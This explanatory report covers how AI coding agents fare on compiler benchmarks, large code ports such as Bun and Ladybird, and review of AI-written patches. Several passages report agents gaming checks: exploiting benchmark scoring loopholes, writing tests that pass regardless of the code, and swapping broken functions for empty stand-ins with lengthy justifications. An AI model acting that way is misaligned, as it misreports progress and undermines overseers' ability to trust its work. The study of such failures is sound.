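Every AI model scored well below TorchInductor, which was itself a weak baseline because it made these programs slower than running them without a compiler. TorchInductor does speed up ordinary PyTorch models, so the slowdown here is little evidence of how it performs on them.

The agents lost mainly because their passes gave wrong results or failed to run. Sonnet 4.6 failed on 38% of the cases. Under the strictest setting, those failures would lower its score to about 0.42 (0.1^0.38), even if all its other passes ran at full speed. When Opus 4.6's passes worked, they ran faster on average than TorchInductor's code, though Opus may have succeeded mostly on the easier cases.

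In the best individual cases, the agents far outperformed TorchInductor. For example, one program rotated the contents of an array and then kept only part of it. TorchInductor split the rotation into many copying steps, too small to show their overall purpose, and needed six GPU kernels. A language model's pass read each element directly from its rotated position, which took one GPU kernel and was three times faster.

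The reverse also happened when an agent replaced a standard pattern with its own code. The compiler no longer recognized the pattern, so it couldn't use FlashAttention, a very fast existing routine. The new InstCombine rules similarly blocked better old ones. In both compilers, an improvement in one place can prevent a bigger one elsewhere, and an agent that measures only its own change won't notice.

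Liu and colleagues also had to guard against agents exploiting the benchmark's scoring. While they were developing the benchmark, between 29% and 50% of submissions from the leading models did this, usually by calling an existing library function for work the pass was supposed to do. Another loophole arose because the test ran the original program first, which could leave its results in the GPU's memory. A pass that calculated nothing and returned a block of unused memory could then be marked correct. Liu and colleagues closed this loophole by running the agent's version first.

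### New features in a small compiler

Agents scored highest on Scorch, a research compiler of about 11,000 lines of Python that extends PyTorch. It is especially useful for sparse tensors, which are large arrays of numbers that are mostly zeros. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested seven agents on 199 Scorch tasks between April 15 and 25, 2026. Nearly all the tasks were to add a new feature, such as an operation, a way to store tensors or an optimization pass.

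| Model | Tasks passed | Patches that broke an existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 31.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22.1% | 45.2% |

These numbers are not comparable with those for LLVM. Scorch is too small and new to count as a mature compiler. The task descriptions, mostly written by a language model that had explored the code, often specify which files to change and what to name the new functions. No experienced maintainer judged the results.

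The benchmark also has no hidden tests. An agent passes if its patch breaks none of Scorch's existing tests and passes the tests that the agent wrote for the new feature. An agent can therefore pass even if its own tests are careless. Two judge models found that 25.5% of the Qwen3-Coder runs they agreed on included tests that would pass whatever the code did. They rarely found serious gaming by the stronger agents.

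Careful testing can make an agent fail a task. Opus 4.7 once wrote about 1,400 lines for a feature that lets programs step through a tensor block by block without copying it. It added 79 tests, one of which checked that the feature made no copy. The code did make a copy by mistake, so that test failed and the agent failed the task. Without that test, the agent would have passed. It had little chance to notice the mistake, because agents were instructed not to run the tests. In more than two thirds of Opus 4.7's failures, the patch passed at least 90% of the agent's own tests, so many of these failures might have been easy to repair.

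Yan and Kjolstad conclude that agents are better at local additions than at changes to the core of the compiler. GPT-5.5's results fit that conclusion. It passed 64% of the tasks that add operations for users but only 51% of those that change the scheduler, the part that decides how loops run. Opus 4.7's results don't fit, because it passed 62% of the user-operation tasks and 73% of the scheduler tasks. It also passed 19 of the 20 tasks that add a storage format. The two models failed on partly different tasks and together solved 84% of the benchmark, so someone who runs both and can tell which patch is right would solve many more tasks than with either alone.

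Opus 4.7 passed 22 percentage points more tasks than Opus 4.6 and broke existing tests much less often. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are the newest models in any of these four studies, and both are well behind the best models of December 2026. Current agents would therefore probably have higher success rates than these studies found, on both LLVM and Scorch. It is harder to predict what share of the patches that pass the tests a maintainer would accept. GPT-5's patches for LLVM bugs passed the tests far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the reviewer rejected similar shares of the patches that passed, 61% and 64%.

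## What have experts achieved by directing agents on large systems?

Since late 2025, several experienced engineers have directed agents on large systems and described how they did it. They could step in much earlier than the maintainer who reviewed GPT-5's LLVM patches, who saw each one only after the model had finished. They could choose the design, stop work that was going wrong and change the instructions.

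Only some of these systems are compilers:

| System | What it does | Is it a compiler? |
|---|---|---|
| Ladybird's JavaScript front end | Translates JavaScript into bytecode, which are instructions for an interpreter | Yes, but it produces no machine code |
| Bun | Runs JavaScript programs outside a browser | Only in part: it translates TypeScript into JavaScript, but Apple's engine JavaScriptCore runs the result |
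| GitHub's Copilot runtime | Runs GitHub's coding agents | No |
| Rue | Translates a new language into machine code | Yes |
| Phargo | Runs PHP programs | No, it is an interpreter, though it needs a lexer and a parser as a compiler does |

Phargo is an exception because the person directing it has never written a lexer and doesn't know Rust, the language the agent writes it in.

### Ladybird: two compilers that had to agree on every byte

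Ladybird is an open-source web browser written mostly in C++. Its founder, Andreas Kling, wanted to move parts of it to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He began with the lexer, parser and bytecode generator of its JavaScript engine. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) reports that the agents Claude Code and Codex produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. He thinks the job would have taken several months by hand.

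Kling decided what to port, in what order, and how the Rust code should look. He steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, which is close supervision for a translation, given that Monperrus typed only 28 prompts for an entire toolchain. Even choosing where to start took some expertise. The parts Kling ported first depend little on the rest of the browser, and test262, the public test suite for JavaScript, covers them well.

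From the beginning, Kling required the old and new compilers to produce identical output, byte for byte. Suppose a script adds two numbers, and the C++ compiler puts them in registers 4 and 5. A Rust compiler that used registers 5 and 6 would fail the check, even though the sum would be the same. The agents therefore had to copy even the old compiler's arbitrary choices, and Kling admits that the result reads like translated C++. But nobody had to judge whether a difference was harmless. The check is also stricter than comparing what programs print. CCC's tests couldn't reveal that one of its optimizations had no effect, but comparing the generated code would have.

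The Rust version caused no regressions in test262's 52,898 tests or 12,461 of Ladybird's own, and JavaScript ran as fast as before. Kling had several AI models check the code for mistakes and bad patterns, then browsed the web with both compilers running side by side to confirm they produced the same output for every script.

This shows that the new compiler behaves like the old one, including any bugs. In March, the team deleted the C++ version, about 20,000 lines (Ladybird, 2026). The developers can now simplify the Rust code without imitating C++, but they have given up their strictest test. Changing how the compiler assigns registers, for example, should change the bytecode, so only the ordinary tests can show whether it is still right.

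Kling's enthusiasm for agents has limits. In June, Willison (2026) quoted Kling's position that the people who introduce a change to Ladybird must also be the ones who decide it belongs there and "who will answer for the consequences", which an agent can't do.

### Bun: a million lines in 11 days

Kling could direct the agents through 25,000 lines of code with small prompts, but Jarred Sumner had more than 20 times as much to port and needed a different method.

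Sumner wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year, using the language Zig. Zig requires programmers to release memory themselves, while JavaScript releases it automatically. Bun has to handle both at once, which led to a long series of crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that caused these problems.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in detail how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in May 2026. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and works for its developer, Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The post therefore also advertises the model, but it's unusually open about what went wrong.

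Before the agents wrote anything, Sumner decided to port everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. Sumner had already ported another project's JavaScript translator from Go to Zig by hand for the first version of Bun. Sumner also decided in advance to keep the architecture and translate as literally as possible, leaving improvements for later.

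Then came the preparation:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's habitual Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide.
2. Agents examined every field of every data structure to work out how long the memory behind it has to remain valid. Rust programmers often have to state this in the code, but Zig programmers don't, so the old program had no ready answer. Two other agents reviewed each proposal.
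3. Sumner read the guide and the list of lifetimes.
4. The agents ported three files as a trial, before starting on all 1,448.

For each file, one agent wrote the Rust code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed what they found. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the author's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong.

One of the bugs they caught involved a pipe, a channel through which two programs exchange data. The Rust code called a library function that closes the pipe a moment later. But Rust frees memory automatically at the end of a block of code, so the library would have used the pipe's memory after it was freed, then freed it a second time. The code compiled without errors and looked plausible.

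At peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. On May 4 alone they added almost 800,000 lines in 48 commits, and none of it worked yet. They made another 6,454 commits over the following ten days, largely to get the code to compile and pass Bun's tests. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis by kiriz, also dates the bulk drafting to May 4 and 5, with up to 90 files in a single commit.

### When 64 agents go wrong

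Two minutes into the full run, agents began disrupting one another. One used a git command that sets aside every agent's unfinished changes, another brought them back, and a third discarded them. Sumner had the instructions changed so that agents could only save specific files.

Later, Sumner asked the agents to get all the code to compile. They replaced many functions that still contained errors with empty stand-ins, which compile, and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to treat any code that needs a paragraph of justification as wrong, and the behavior stopped within a few hours.

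In both cases Sumner corrected the instructions and left the code to the agents. This uses an expert's time efficiently, because one sentence can change what 64 agents do. But someone has to notice the problem first, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output. At that point the agents were checking their code with the Rust compiler, which accepts empty functions.

Expertise didn't prevent every mishap. Some of Bun's tests write gigabytes to disk or start 10,000 processes, and the machine crashed several times even after Sumner had put limits on them.

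The main measure of the port's correctness was Bun's own test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could test the Rust version without translation. On Debian Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On May 14, with every test passing on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the port.

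A failing test didn't always mean that the new code was wrong. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and checked for an error, because the old version would have run out of stack space, the memory that nested function calls use. The Rust version used less stack space, so it read the file correctly and failed the test. Somebody has to recognize such a result as an improvement, as with the LLVM test that failed on the agents' shorter code.

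At Anthropic's list prices, the work before the merge cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who know Bun thoroughly would have needed a year. They could have taken longer, because people keep adding features to the old program during a rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives the example of a rewrite planned for nine months that takes 18 or more for this reason. The old program had little time to change during the 11-day Bun rewrite.

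Sumner reviewed the port by checking that the reviewing agents caught discrepancies and by comparing a lot of the Rust code with the Zig original. He could not have read all of it, because the merge added just over a million lines. Reading them in those 11 days, at eight hours a day, would have required a pace of about three lines a second.

### What Bun's tests and reviewers missed

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Sumner traces most of them to code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

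For example, one bug involved an assertion, which is a check that something is true. In Zig, an assertion is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates the expression inside it. The Rust version used a form of assertion that the compiler removes from finished programs, along with the expression inside it. In this case, the expression added a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page while a developer edits it. Updates therefore failed in the finished program but worked in the version that developers use for debugging.

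Another regression came from an agent's placeholder number. Bun stores long file names in blocks of 2,048, but the Rust code used blocks of 64, with a comment marking this as a stand-in until a later phase. This lowered the number of such names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. Two reviewing agents missed the error despite the comment, and a million checks also failed to catch it. The lower limit also exposed an old off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

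These 19 faults appeared before the port had a regular release. Users could try it in a test version, and Anthropic shipped it inside Claude Code from June 17. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that Claude Code contained the new Bun and that version 1.4.0 still had no regular release. Claude Code is a demanding test because it runs on millions of machines, but other programs use other parts of Bun, so more faults were likely to emerge.

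The port improved Bun. The new version fixes 128 bugs that the old one still has. In one test that builds the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Not all of this came from the translation, because the team also improved its tools for finding leaks. The team has since run 11 rounds of AI security review and tested Bun's parsers on random inputs 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes, and a human reviewed each one.

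Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that five years earlier Sumner had "beginner energy" and produced mediocre engineering by jumping into problems before being equipped to solve them. Even if that is fair, this port needed knowledge of Bun more than general engineering skill. Sumner had spent those five years on Bun and could tell at a glance whether a piece of Rust did what the Zig had done.

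### Copilot's runtime: one component at a time

GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime, the harness for its coding agents, was even larger than Bun's but went much more slowly. Stephen Toub, a Distinguished Engineer at GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, led the move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

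*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) explains that the team wanted programs in six languages to be able to include the runtime directly. That was impractical while the runtime depended on Node.js, the software that runs the TypeScript version.

Toub chose the gradual approach that Sumner had rejected. Agents replaced one component at a time, and the team merged the results in 128 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before they are merged. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the N-API interface connected the new Rust components with the remaining TypeScript. The port took 14.5 weeks, during which GitHub shipped 135 releases and the rest of the team kept adding features.

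Both choices make sense. Porting everything at once over a short period avoids temporary code, but none of the new code can run until nearly all of it is ported. GitHub released the new code to users in small portions, so when a fault appeared, usually only a few recent changes could have caused it.

*Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) describes how Toub divided large components among several agent sessions, each with its own branch of the code. The session-management component required 15 agent sessions. Someone then has to combine the results. The existing end-to-end tests, which use the whole program as a user would, ran against the new components throughout.

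The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines of new Rust, far too many to review each one carefully line by line. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines.

The usual figures for the project are $120,000 in tokens and about three weeks of Toub's time. GitHub advertised it as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", which Jovanović considers true only in a narrow sense. Toub's colleagues built the connections to other languages, worked on the build system and reviewed the changes. The three weeks don't include their hours, so the total human time was higher. The same caveat applies to Toub's estimate that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents, since part of a team did help.

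In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime is three to six times faster as a separate process and six to 21 times faster inside another program, though running it inside another program was not yet the default in October. Bun became only 2–5% faster. The difference probably has little to do with the agents. Bun's old code was in Zig, which compiles to efficient machine code as Rust does, while the old Copilot runtime needed a JavaScript engine to run.

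### Rue: nothing to copy

Unlike Kling, Sumner and Toub, who each started with a working program, Steve Klabnik started with an idea for a programming language that would keep Rust's memory safety but be easier to learn. He had spent eight years on Rust's core team and was lead author of its official handbook, according to The Stack.

Klabnik wondered whether one person could create a language without money or a team. In *Thirteen years of Rust and the birth of Rue*, Klabnik (2025) admits to making a mess of the first attempt, earlier in 2025, but doesn't explain why. Klabnik started again in December, working in the evenings after work, and within a week the language, Rue, had a compiler that produced working programs. According to a post by Claude quoted in The Stack, Klabnik directed, reviewed and "made the hard design decisions", while Claude wrote most of the code.

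For a language like this, the hard decisions are about what programs should mean. Rust has complicated rules about which parts of a program may change a piece of data and when. Rue replaces them with simpler rules, but these make it harder to build linked data structures, such as trees. Rue has a written specification, with 777 tests by early January 2026, so an agent can check whether the compiler follows the rules. Neither the tests nor any existing compiler can show whether the simpler rules are a good trade.

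The compiler is also very far from mature. Klabnik called the language "very janky", said it lacked basic features and was sure the code generator contained bugs. Rue had no text strings in its first months, so it couldn't print "Hello, world". Six months later, a description of the project on Neward's site still included a warning that it wasn't ready for real use.

Rue is weak evidence that agents are much worse at new compilers than at ports. Klabnik worked on it in the evenings, without a $165,000 budget, and treats it as a hobby to drop when it stops being fun. The models of December 2025 are also a year old now. His failed first attempt is perhaps more informative, because it shows that someone with his experience can direct an agent and still get nothing worth keeping.

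### Phargo: what happens without an expert?

The person behind Phargo, who writes as ekinertac, cheerfully admits to understanding almost nothing of the code. An AI is building an interpreter for PHP, the language in which much of the web runs, and ekinertac mostly types "looks good, continue". ekinertac (2026), in *I Don’t Know Rust. My AI Is Rewriting PHP in It Anyway*, published in July, describes the loop:

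1. The AI sorts the failing tests in PHP's own suite and picks the largest group that it can fix.
2. It writes the missing code.
3. It runs the suite again, which takes about seven minutes.
4. If more tests pass, the new code stays. Otherwise ekinertac tells the AI to look again.

In early July, Phargo passed 3,844 of the 22,037 tests, or 17.4%. By ekinertac's estimate, it could pass at most 40–45%, because the rest cover extensions that Phargo deliberately omits. On that estimate, it already passed about two fifths of the tests it could pass. It could also install WordPress, the widely used publishing system, and display its front page and administration pages. The front page took 7.1 seconds, compared with 0.126 seconds in the real PHP.

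The tests exposed a class of bug in which Phargo accepted a feature but did nothing with it. The command for copying an object returned nothing, the command for removing an element from a list left it there, and an error handler that should have caught every error caught none. ekinertac says these bugs would have survived a demonstration, or a review by somebody who can't read Rust. An expert reading the code might have noticed an empty command, but might equally have missed it, as Bun's reviewers missed the temporary number.

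For weeks, the script that compared Phargo's output with the expected text was broken. It counted the difference between Windows and Linux line endings as an error, so almost every test with more than one line of output failed, even when the printed text looked identical. Changing one line of code fixed the script, and hundreds of tests passed at once. PHP's own test runner had always allowed for the difference, so somebody who knew it well might have found the fault on the first day. But ekinertac needed no knowledge of interpreters to think the stalled score looked suspicious.

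The lack of an expert probably matters more for the design. Choosing the largest group of failing tests to fix is a sensible way to raise the score, but the score doesn't measure speed. The AI started with a design that walks the program's syntax tree as it runs, which is simple but slow. The usual remedy is bytecode, which Phargo added only recently. Someone who had built an interpreter before would have considered it at the beginning.

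It's tempting to set Phargo's 17.4% beside Bun's 100% and call the difference the value of an expert. The two projects differ in too many other ways:

- Sumner's agents translated existing source code. Phargo contains none of PHP's code, so the AI has to work out PHP's behavior and choose its own design.
- PHP is an especially hard target, as the first ProgramBench results showed.
- Sumner had 64 agents, a large budget and a model that was not yet public. Phargo was running on its author's own development machine, where one test used up all the memory and forced a restart.
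- The Bun figure describes a finished port, and the Phargo figure is a snapshot of unfinished work. On the evening of May 4, none of Bun's Rust code worked either.

Even a port of PHP by Sumner would not show how much expertise adds, because, unlike Phargo, it would have source code to translate. Measuring that would require randomly assigning experts and novices to runs with the same task, model and budget. Phargo does show that a person who can't read the code can get surprisingly far with a test suite that experts spent three decades writing.

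### Does success at porting carry over to new compilers?

Jones doubted that Claude could have divided CCC into phases and connected them without detailed instructions. Bun's agents hardly faced that problem, because the old program already consisted of 1,448 files that fitted together. Each agent could translate its file without having to work out what the others would contain.

The exceptions were two problems where the old program had no answer to copy, so the agents needed more preparation and more repair. The first arose because Sumner wanted to split the Rust code into about 100 separately compiled units, where the Zig code had been a single one. The new units depended on each other in circles, which Rust doesn't allow. Sumner calls this the trickiest kind of error in the port. One workflow decided where the code should go and another moved it, and the compiler then reported about 16,000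 errors. The second problem was the lifetimes, which also needed a project of their own. The agents solved both problems within days, under an expert's direction.

Experienced engineers on the .NET runtime, Microsoft's large and mature system for running C# and other languages, gave tasks to Copilot's coding agent for ten months. Microsoft reports that 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests were merged. According to daily.dev's summary, the agent succeeded at 84.7% of cleanup and removal tasks but only 54.5% of performance tasks, and it was weak at architectural judgment. Its overall success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% as the engineers improved its setup instructions, though better models also arrived during those ten months and may explain some of the rise.

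How much of the porting experience applies therefore depends on the compiler. Moving an existing compiler to a safer language is the same kind of job as porting Ladybird, and a team with equally good tests can reasonably hope for a similar result. Porting GCC or LLVM would be a far larger job, but the Bun example suggests that size alone is not a serious obstacle.

Writing a new compiler for an old language is harder than porting one. The agent still has an oracle to check its work against, but it has to find its own design, and CCC ended up generating code that uses one register for most operations. In Ladybird's port, the C++ code already specified how to assign registers and the agents only had to copy it, so their success is weak evidence of whether they could have designed it well.

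With a new language, the expert also has to define what programs mean. Once a designer like Klabnik has done so, an agent could write a simple, slow interpreter and test the compiler against it. That would catch many code-generation bugs, although the same model might misread the specification in the same way when writing both programs.

A port also preserves people's knowledge of the program, which tests don't measure. Sumner says that anyone who understands Bun's Zig code can understand the Rust, because it has the same structure and mostly the same names. The team could therefore start fixing bugs in a million lines of code it had not written. When an agent builds a compiler from scratch, nobody has that knowledge when it is finished. Even Klabnik, who reviewed Rue throughout, could say only that its code generator surely had bugs, not where they were.

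## What does expert review catch, and can reviewers keep up?

A reviewer who knows a program well may reject a change that passes every test. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR measured how often this happens to patches that agents wrote for the reported problems in SWE-bench Verified. Newer models can resolve nearly all of these problems.

Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 patches by human developers that the projects had previously accepted. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. All but 31 of the model-written patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

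This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so reviewers evidently disagree about the same code. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the problems, the model's adjusted score is 50%.

On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores, or 35 points lower without the correction. These figures imply that the maintainers accepted somewhat under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The LLVM maintainer who reviewed GPT-5's compiler bug repairs accepted a similar share, 39%, although the other maintainers were mostly reviewing small fixes to Python libraries.

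The correction is rough because 47 patches are too few to estimate the human rate precisely. The true rate could easily be 55% or 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. But the gap would still be about 18 points at 55% and about 30 at 80%, so the main finding holds.

### Why maintainers said no

METR's maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. The most serious was that the patch didn't solve the problem or had bugs of its own. They rejected other patches for breaking unrelated code. The mildest reason was poor code quality, which meant the patch worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

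The reasons patches were rejected varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in that area.

METR doesn't claim that agents are unable to pass review. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, while human developers usually revise their work. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is more than a year old.

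In June 2026 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark meant to turn maintainers' judgment into fixed criteria. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They sorted their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from accepting a change, and lesser points such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

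Some of the criteria check things that ordinary tests don't. For example, the agent's own tests must fail on the old code, since a test that already passed can't show that the repair worked. Other checks limit which files the agent may change. A language model judges qualities such as readability. The maintainers also tried to get deliberately bad solutions past their own criteria, and wrote unusual but valid ones to check that the criteria accepted them.

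In one task, an agent has to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning a C++ program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning will be written there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the solution scores zero. No test of the program's current behavior would have found the fault, though a zero seems harsh for something one review comment would fix.

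Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. The table shows some scores on both versions.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |

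These scores can be lower than acceptance rates, because a solution that passes every blocker can still lose points for style. Opus 5.5 must therefore have cleared all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its runs, and probably in more. For the older scores, a run scores zero if the agent looked up the solution on the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Opus 5.5 lost 9 points on the new version and Gemini 4 Argon lost 21. One possible reason is the new emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness. A task may describe a bug in one part of the program when a neighboring part has the same bug, and a thorough agent fixes both. The agents that extended LLVM had a similar weakness. Their most common fault was writing a rule that covered little more than the reported example. But the tasks also became larger and more varied, so thoroughness may explain only part of the drop.

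In its audits, Cognition also often found subtle faults in the code that the projects had merged, and its reference solution differs from the merged change in 80% of the new tasks. In one case, an agent found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the project.

### An automated reviewer that needs an example

*Archer* (Ni and Li, July 2026) tested how much reviewers miss in a compiler by using an agent to review changes to LLVM's optimizer.

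Experienced reviewers remember what has gone wrong before. Archer gets a substitute for this memory from 317 past fixes for miscompilations, the oldest from 2017:

1. A language model reads each fix and writes down the rule it was meant to protect, which Ni and Li call an obligation. One such rule says that after rewriting a certain kind of choice between two values, the compiler must check again whether an `nsw` mark still holds.
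2. A second model writes a short piece of code before and after a faulty optimization that breaks the rule.
3. Alive2 checks whether the two pieces really differ in meaning. If they don't, Archer discards the rule.
4. A third model condenses what remains, 188 cases in all, into short lists for 45 of LLVM's passes.

For each new change, the agent receives the list of rules for the affected pass and looks for ways the change could break them. It can search LLVM's source code and language manual, but not the internet. When it suspects an error, it modifies the tests that came with the change until one of them might trigger the error.

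Archer reports a bug only if it has a program that the changed compiler handles wrongly and the unchanged compiler handles correctly. The second requirement excludes bugs that were already in LLVM, which whoever made the change shouldn't have to answer for.

This strictness is needed because language models can give convincing explanations of bugs that don't exist. Somebody then has to work through each explanation to find out, which takes much longer than checking a program that fails. Ni and Li tried four commercial tools, including GitHub Copilot and Codex with GPT-5.5, on changes known to have introduced miscompilations. The tools mostly commented on things like style and incomplete code comments, and most of their reports were false or unrelated to the actual bug.

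In one change that Archer examined, LLVM moved a calculation out of a loop. The loop added x to a counter and compared the sum with 1. The change made LLVM compare the counter with 1 − x instead, which it can calculate once before the loop starts. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison also carried the mark `samesign`, which the change left in place even where it was no longer true:

| Counter = −1, x = 1 | Numbers compared | Is the mark true? |
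|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 and 1 | Yes |
| After the change | −1 and 0 | No |

The false mark makes the result poison, and the program's next step depends on that result. Archer's list for this pass led the agent to suspect the mark. Alive2 wrongly reported that the new code was correct, apparently because of the loop, so Archer also ran both versions in an interpreter that detects undefined behavior. Only the new version failed.

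### What LLVM's reviewers had let through

Ni and Li ran Archer on 398 changes to LLVM's optimizer from January and February 2026.

| | Still open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 70 | 328 |
| Changes with a reported bug | 15 (21%) | 36 (11%) |
| Miscompilations | 12 | 22 |
| Crashes | 3 | 14 |

LLVM's developers have fixed 33 of the 51 reported bugs, confirmed another 11 and rejected three. The other four reports were still unanswered. One lead maintainer wrote that there were "few false positives" and that the analysis was "generally on-point".

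The bugs in open changes are less worrying, because reviewers could still have found them. The closed changes had been through review, but GitHub labels both merged and dropped changes "closed," and Ni and Li don't separate the two. Still, developers later fixed 26 of the 36 bugs in closed changes, and they would have had little reason to fix abandoned code. So roughly one reviewed change in ten probably had a bug that both the tests and the reviewers had missed. The changes were not especially long, averaging about 71 lines.

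Human approval is therefore weaker evidence that a compiler change is correct. Some of the GPT-5 patches that LLVM's maintainer accepted may also have contained bugs.

A review by Archer costs about $2.50 and takes 15 minutes, so running it on every optimizer change would cost LLVM roughly $500 a month. In a second experiment, Ni and Li ran it on 47 older changes that had each introduced a known miscompilation. It missed many bugs, which they acknowledge as "a significant gap in recall", so a reviewer can't conclude that a change is correct just because Archer finds nothing.

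Some of those misses may be due to the model. Archer used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found every bug that two weaker models found and more, so the models of December 2026 would probably do better. Without the lists of rules, Archer found only about half as many bugs with any of the three models. An automated reviewer can therefore save experts time but still depend on their knowledge, in this case on nine years of their bug fixes.

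Archer also checks only part of what a reviewer checks. It looks for crashes and wrong results, so a new rule that makes programs slower can pass, as can a change that nobody will want to maintain.

### Cheap to write, expensive to review

LLVM was short of reviewers before agents could write patches, and agents increase the number of changes without adding people who can judge them. The project has more than 5,000 contributors and receives hundreds of changes a day. One of its lead maintainers, quoted by Ni and Li, says the lack of review capacity discourages contributors and lets bad changes in.

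A contributor to the forum of Modular, which develops the programming language Mojo, argues in *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era* that requiring a human in the loop doesn't reduce reviewers' work. In the contributor's example, a small feature would have taken an hour to write by hand but took about five minutes to get from an AI. The maintainers would have rejected either version because of constraints the contributor didn't know about, and the contributor says the reviewer's work is the same in both cases.

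That is true of a single change, but people who write code faster can also send more changes. If a review takes half an hour, someone who spends an hour writing one change by hand creates half an hour of work for the reviewer, while someone who needs five minutes per change can create six hours of work in the same time. The effort of writing code used to limit how much of it strangers could send. The contributor's argument is weaker than their suggestion that an AI could check earlier discussions before anyone writes the code, which would prevent some hopeless changes.

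LLVM tightened its rules as the review load grew. In June 2025, according to Willison (2025), LLVM described its policy as liberal and only encouraged contributors to check generated code. In the forum thread *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, a developer pointed to an AI-assisted change that had drawn more than 100 review comments. Its author called the code terrible. The developer warned that reviewers would soon burn out if LLVM welcomed both newcomers and AI-written code, and preferred to give up the AI-written code. An early draft of new rules, *LLVM AI tool policy: start small, no slop*, encouraged newcomers to keep their first contributions below 150 lines, not counting tests.

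LLVM's council announced in *LLVM AI tool policy: human in the loop* that it had accepted a different version of the policy after finding broad support for it. *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the note in LLVM's code repository, cites a rise in AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" during 2025 as the reason.

The *LLVM AI Tool Use Policy* lets contributors use any tool, but they must read everything it produces before asking anyone else to read it. They count as the authors, so they must be able to answer questions about the work, and they must disclose when a substantial part of it came from an AI. Agents may not act in the project's spaces without human approval, and review tools may not post comments that no human has checked.

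The principle behind these rules is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time needed to review it. LLVM calls contributions that fall short "extractive". It leaves this judgment to the maintainers and suggests that contributors make a change smaller or more useful. One good example it gives is a change submitted with an Alive2 proof, which saves the reviewer some of the checking. Archer's failing programs also save reviewers some checking, by showing that a change is wrong.

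LLVM bans anyone from using AI on problems it has labeled "good first issue", even if the result would be perfect. These problems are seldom urgent, and the project keeps them so that newcomers can learn. LLVM needs some of those newcomers to become reviewers later.

### 13,000 lines for OCaml

In late 2025, Joel Reymont submitted a much larger change to OCaml, a programming language with its own compilers. He had used AI, mostly Claude, to add support for DWARF, a standard format for the information that debuggers need. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, a maintainer rejected it because of copyright concerns, a lack of reviewers and a poor fit with the way the project works.

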